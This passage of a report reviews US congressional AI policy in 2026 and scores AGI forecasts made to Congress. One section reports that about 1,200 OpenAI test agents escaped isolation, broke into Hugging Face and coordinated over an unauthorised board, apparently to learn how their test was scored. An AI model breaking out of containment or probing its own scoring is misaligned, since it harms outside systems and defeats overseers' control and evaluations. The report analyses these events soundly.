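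Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models with a foreword by House committee chairmen. None of its five main findings mentions AGI. The chairmen compared Chinese AI with Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well enough. They found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, and that the United States had no alternative at the same price and performance. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

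These chairmen also urged speed, but while the commission had worried about who would build the most powerful system first, they were worried about cheap, adequate systems that a small business might choose without asking who built them. A government AGI programme would not address that concern unless it also gave the results away.

In the report, the chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, being first is worth less than the commission assumed, because a rival can copy part of the leader's work once the leader puts a product on the market. A secret government project might avoid this, but only by keeping its AGI from almost everyone who could use it.

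### After the election

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted mandatory testing, so the accord was no substitute for their bill.

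Five weeks later the Democrats won both chambers. They will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. AI had become an election issue, but not mainly because of AGI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres and that, in one exit poll, 56 per cent called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll grouped voters angry about electricity bills with those afraid of extinction. The firm saw support in both parties for regulation ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. William Lawrence, newly elected in Michigan as an opponent of local data centres, had called for a pause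 on AI development.

Members who want limits also gained a new organisation in November, when a group from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. It had more than two dozen members by the end of the month. Its three chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer, who had served on the 2024 task force, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. If an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, they plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. Members could join because they worry about faulty medical software or want to support innovation, so the size of the caucus doesn't show how many expect AGI or fear loss of control.

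The leading regulatory bill at the end of the year was the FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, all of which Toner had recommended in September 2024. The main dispute was over state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original text would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in those three areas. Trahan wanted federal law to set a minimum standard and let stricter state laws stand.

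This dispute has already defeated other attempts. In July 2025 the Senate kept a federal override of state AI laws out of President Trump's tax and spending package, and in December negotiators left it out of the defence act even though Trump supported it. Thierer had complained in 2024 that the House task force put off the question, and two years later Congress still had not settled it.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was also revising the bill to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Auditors could check for this without deciding what AGI is. Marcus had told Blumenthal in May 2023 that self-improving AI might be 2 years away or 20, and Aschenbrenner had expected it to turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared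 to go ahead without him.

Obernolte had another reason to hurry. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill he had co-written before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The bill would establish the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law within the Commerce Department and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. In December 2024 Obernolte had said Congress had "some runway", but he now had about a month left to pass his own version of federal AI rules.

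### Chips in the final defence bill

Legislators found it easiest to agree on keeping advanced chips from China. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding three export bills to the final defence package for fiscal year 2027. Lau and colleagues reported that the updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently end Chinese purchases of the most advanced chips and stop Chinese users from renting them remotely. The Chip Security Act is meant to make chips traceable after they leave the country, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines.

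The ban on remote access would address the US-China commission's 2024 complaint that Chinese companies were renting restricted chips through cloud services. Members who want to win a race to AGI can support the bills because they would slow China, and members who want limits can support them because a larger American lead might leave more time for safety tests, as Amodei had hoped in 2023. But legislators also have many reasons unrelated to AGI to keep the chips from China's armed forces.

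In 2025, senators proposed tighter controls on exports of advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which Tom Cotton introduced in May, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill in October, but the final bill left it out.

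The three bills were not yet law, and both chambers still had to pass the package. In 2025, NVIDIA and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese companies could.

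## How the forecasts given to Congress have fared

Amodei's forecast about biological weapons, the most specific in the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings, covered a period of two to three years that ended in July 2026. As of December 2026, Saunders's three-year forecast for AGI was still running, and its period ends in September 2027.

How a forecast scores depends on its exact wording, and witnesses sometimes changed their wording within an afternoon. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei wrote of a "substantial risk" that AI would supply every missing step for a biological attack. Later that day he told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*. "Likely" normally means more than an even chance, while a substantial risk could be 10 per cent. Bengio wrote that human-level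 AI could take "a few years to a couple of decades", but aloud he said "a few years or decades", which has no upper limit. The table uses the written version where there is one.

| Witness | Date | Claim | Horizon | What would settle it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2023 | AGI "may take a long time. I'm not sure" | None | Nothing | No forecast to score |
| Altman | May 2023 | OpenAI has no plans to train GPT-5 within six months | November 2023 | OpenAI's records | No public sign that it was false; GPT-5 came out in August 2025 |
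| Amodei | July 2023 | "Substantial risk" that AI could supply all the missing steps for a biological attack, without safeguards | July 2025 to July 2026 | Trials of novices using models without safeguards | Window closed, capability not shown |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Truly autonomous AI will take longer than that, but perhaps not much longer | After July 2026 | An agreed test of "truly autonomous" | Open |
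| Bengio | July 2023 | AI will match people at most cognitive tasks in a few years to a couple of decades | About 2026 to 2043 | Such a system, or none by 2043 | Open |
| Russell | July 2023 | More data and computing power alone are "unlikely" to lead to AGI | None | AGI built with no new ideas | Open |
| Dally | September 2023 | Uncontrollable AGI is "science fiction"; AI will never seize power by itself | Unlimited | One counterexample | Main claim untested; a supporting claim has failed |
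| Toner | September 2024 | Many insiders expect AGI within 10 or 20 years, some in 1 to 3 | September 2025 to 2044 | AGI, or none by each date | The one-year forecast failed; the others are open |
| Saunders | September 2024 | AGI is plausible in as little as three years | September 2027 | AI that can do most jobs | Open |

### Why so few have a score

Altman gave no date, and most of the others gave a range or a possibility. Bengio's forecast would not be wrong if there were no AGI in 2040, and Saunders's would not be wrong if there were none in 2027, because he said only that AGI by then was plausible.

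The forecasts would have been easier to judge if they had been given as probabilities. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 10 per cent forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way. Among these witnesses, only Saunders gave a probability with a date, and it was for AI that could be catastrophically dangerous, not for AGI. He also said "10 per cent or more", which isn't an exact figure. Even with an exact figure, one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. People trust a meteorologist's 10 per cent because they can check how often it rained on hundreds of such days.

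The definition of AGI has also changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields" (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). A system that only equals a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant might meet this description but not the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people. Saunders used the charter's definition, so an announcement of AGI by OpenAI next summer under the looser description would not make his scenario come true.

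Toner warned senators in 2024 that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect. She also described what insiders believed, and her description could be accurate even if every insider was wrong.

Senator Blumenthal made the forecast that failed most clearly. In July 2023 he said superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but it had not arrived by July 2025. The witnesses' version of the forecast could hardly have failed, because it included qualifications that he left out.

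### Amodei's biological forecast

Amodei's written forecast described what would happen without safeguards. Anthropic had already trained its model to refuse dangerous biological requests and built systems to detect and stop users who made them. If an ordinary customer could not get help with a weapon in 2026, that might only mean the safeguards worked, so the fair test is what a model can do without them. Amodei also warned that bad actors might steal a model, build one or adapt an open one, so safeguards at careful companies would not remove all of the danger.

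The first evidence came in July 2025, at the start of the period he had forecast. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online, as "High" for biological and chemical capability, the level it uses for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and had chosen the classification as a precaution. The classification therefore shows only that a leading laboratory could no longer dismiss the possibility.

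The best direct test is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave some of them access to AI models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet alone. Everyone was asked to do laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from genetic material. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were also too small to rule out chance.

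The trial's result is evidence against the strongest reading of Amodei's forecast, but with so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI. It also used models from mid-2025, the start of his forecast window, and models improved a great deal over the following year. No comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026.

Whether the trial measured the right thing depends on which version of Amodei's forecast it is meant to test. In writing, he was mainly concerned with specialised knowledge, and a novice could have all of it and still ruin an experiment through clumsiness. But in his spoken statement he said that AI would enable "many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", which would also require them to do the laboratory work.

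The latest evidence comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. That threshold is higher than anything Amodei described to the senators, since an attacker could use a known pathogen instead of a novel one. However, well-resourced groups can often hire experts, and Amodei was worried about people who can't. Anthropic's statement does not settle whether Mythos 5 could replace experts for those people. Anthropic was also judging its own model, and its chief executive had made the forecast.

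Amodei was right that AI's help with biology would become a serious concern within two to three years, but the capability he described remains unproven. Nobody can score his forecast on that basis, because if "substantial risk" meant a 25 per cent chance, the capability would probably not have appeared on time even if his estimate was correct. The lack of a large AI-assisted attack doesn't count much against him either, since he forecast what AI would make possible, not what terrorists would do.

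He also told senators that without restraints on AI by 2025 or 2026, "we're going to have a really bad time". Congress enacted no binding restraints on AI developers in that period, but companies adopted some of their own, so the condition in his warning, an absence of restraints, was not fully met.

### From minutes to hours

In July 2023 Amodei also advised the subcommittee to make policy for where AI would be in two to three years, which he said might be "radically different". Russell relayed a similar forecast from Hassabis, who expected the chatbots of 2023 to look trivial within a couple of years. Both forecasts have held up well, though neither was about AGI.

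METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the model OpenAI was selling when Altman testified. In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

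This is an increase of at least 270 times, or about eight doublings in three years. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its tests contain too few tasks of that length. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the figures for some recent models by up to 20 per cent. More importantly, a 50 per cent success rate on well-specified software tasks is far from what most employers want.

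ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, is closer to the cognitive definition of AGI. A system has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games without instructions, like the child with the new card game. People can solve all the games, but when the test was released no leading model scored more than about 0.5 per cent. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

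GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, when run with software that used OpenAI's own method for managing its memory. The lower score is better for comparing companies because it comes from the test's standard software. The difference between the two scores shows how much a system's ability depends on what engineers build around the model. ARC Prize said it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI, which is sensible because a system could master short games and still be unable to run a school or a building site.

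Russell's list of language models' weaknesses, such as their inability to deliberate at length before answering, soon became outdated. From late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and its successors worked through long chains of reasoning before they answered. In September 2026, according to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

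This does not refute Russell's main claim. He told the senators that research groups were already looking for ways around these weaknesses, and that complacency was "not advisable". The progress may even support him, because training models to reason at length was arguably a new idea and not just more data and computing power, though an enthusiast could call it another kind of scaling. The word "alone" makes his claim very hard to test, because companies increase computing power and change their methods at the same time.

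### Saunders's three years

Developers have made the most progress on the first part of Saunders's definition of AGI, the ability to work alone for long periods. Time horizons have lengthened, and Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system was useful but not yet autonomous. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours.

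*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more independent check, in which AI agents worked on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they suggest that doing the work and judging its quality are separate skills.

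The second part, most jobs, is clearly unmet. Much paid work is physical, and even in offices the effects are modest so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, but the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, which is a large effect on a small group. Firms take time to adopt new tools, so these figures understate what AI can do, but a machine that could do most jobs better than people would probably have had a larger effect.

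Eight doublings in three years is about one every four and a half months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach a full working month, about 167 hours, around June 2027, so Saunders's date of September 2027 is not absurd. But this calculation extends the trend beyond the point where METR trusts its own measurements, and a system that completes half of all month-long software projects would still be unable to do most jobs.

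Saunders's other forecast, at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophically dangerous AI by about September 2027, is closer to coming true. He had named autonomous cyberattacks as one of the dangers of AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Saunders did not define "catastrophically dangerous", so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra already qualifies.

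### Dally and the agents that got out

Dally told senators that AI models would "never seize power by themselves". This claim was stronger than any made by the people who worried about AI, and a single counterexample would refute it. He based it partly on the idea that an AI "resides exactly where we put it" and can affect only what people connect it to.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents that it believed it had isolated. The agents broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell worked when she testified. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mostly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

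These agents did not stay where OpenAI had put them. Dally's main claim still holds, because it was about AGI that nobody can control, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it discovered what they had done. He could also point out that they affected only what they were connected to, but that is not very reassuring when the engineers do not know all the connections.

In *Senate Hearing 118-154*, Dally proposed putting a human between an AI's output and any grievous harm. That is good advice for a system that recommends a medical treatment, but it is much harder to follow with 1,200 agents that send one another tens of thousands of messages. Dally also acknowledged in his written testimony that the most advanced models might have unexpected abilities that are difficult to detect, which is a reason for more caution.

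### Forecasts in 2026

Three more years of evidence have not brought forecasters together.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, scenario of April 2025 | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
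| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay AGI. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the forecast dates for the weaker and stronger definitions are four years apart.

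The institute's 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80), so their even-odds date would be later than 2050.

However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives much more weight to the fast trends. Its 2027 date comes from a detailed scenario, not a median, and the group has since revised its forecasts. But in April 2026 Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which is hard to reconcile with a date as late as 2050.

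### What members could have known

A legislator who expected AGI in 2050 would have agreed with the median expert of 2026, so it would be unfair to call members of the 118th Congress foolish for not planning for AGI in 2027. The measurements that now make the early dates look more credible did not exist yet. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later.

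The same spread does not support the view of any member who was sure AGI was far away. Serious scientists told the subcommittee in 2023 that it might come within a few years, and if experts cannot rule this out in 2026, nobody could have ruled it out then. Congress could reasonably have concluded only that the date was very uncertain and that the early end of the range deserved some weight.

Members could also test the witnesses' forecasts without waiting for AGI. Amodei had told them in July 2023 that things AI could not do often became routine within a couple of years. Fourteen months later, Saunders gave them an example, the gold medal that OpenAI's system had won in a computing competition. A member who remembered Amodei's statement would then have had good reason to ask for better measurements of AI progress. Such work would have been inexpensive and early if AGI was due in 2050, and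 if AGI was due in 2028, work begun in 2024 would still have had about four years to produce something useful.
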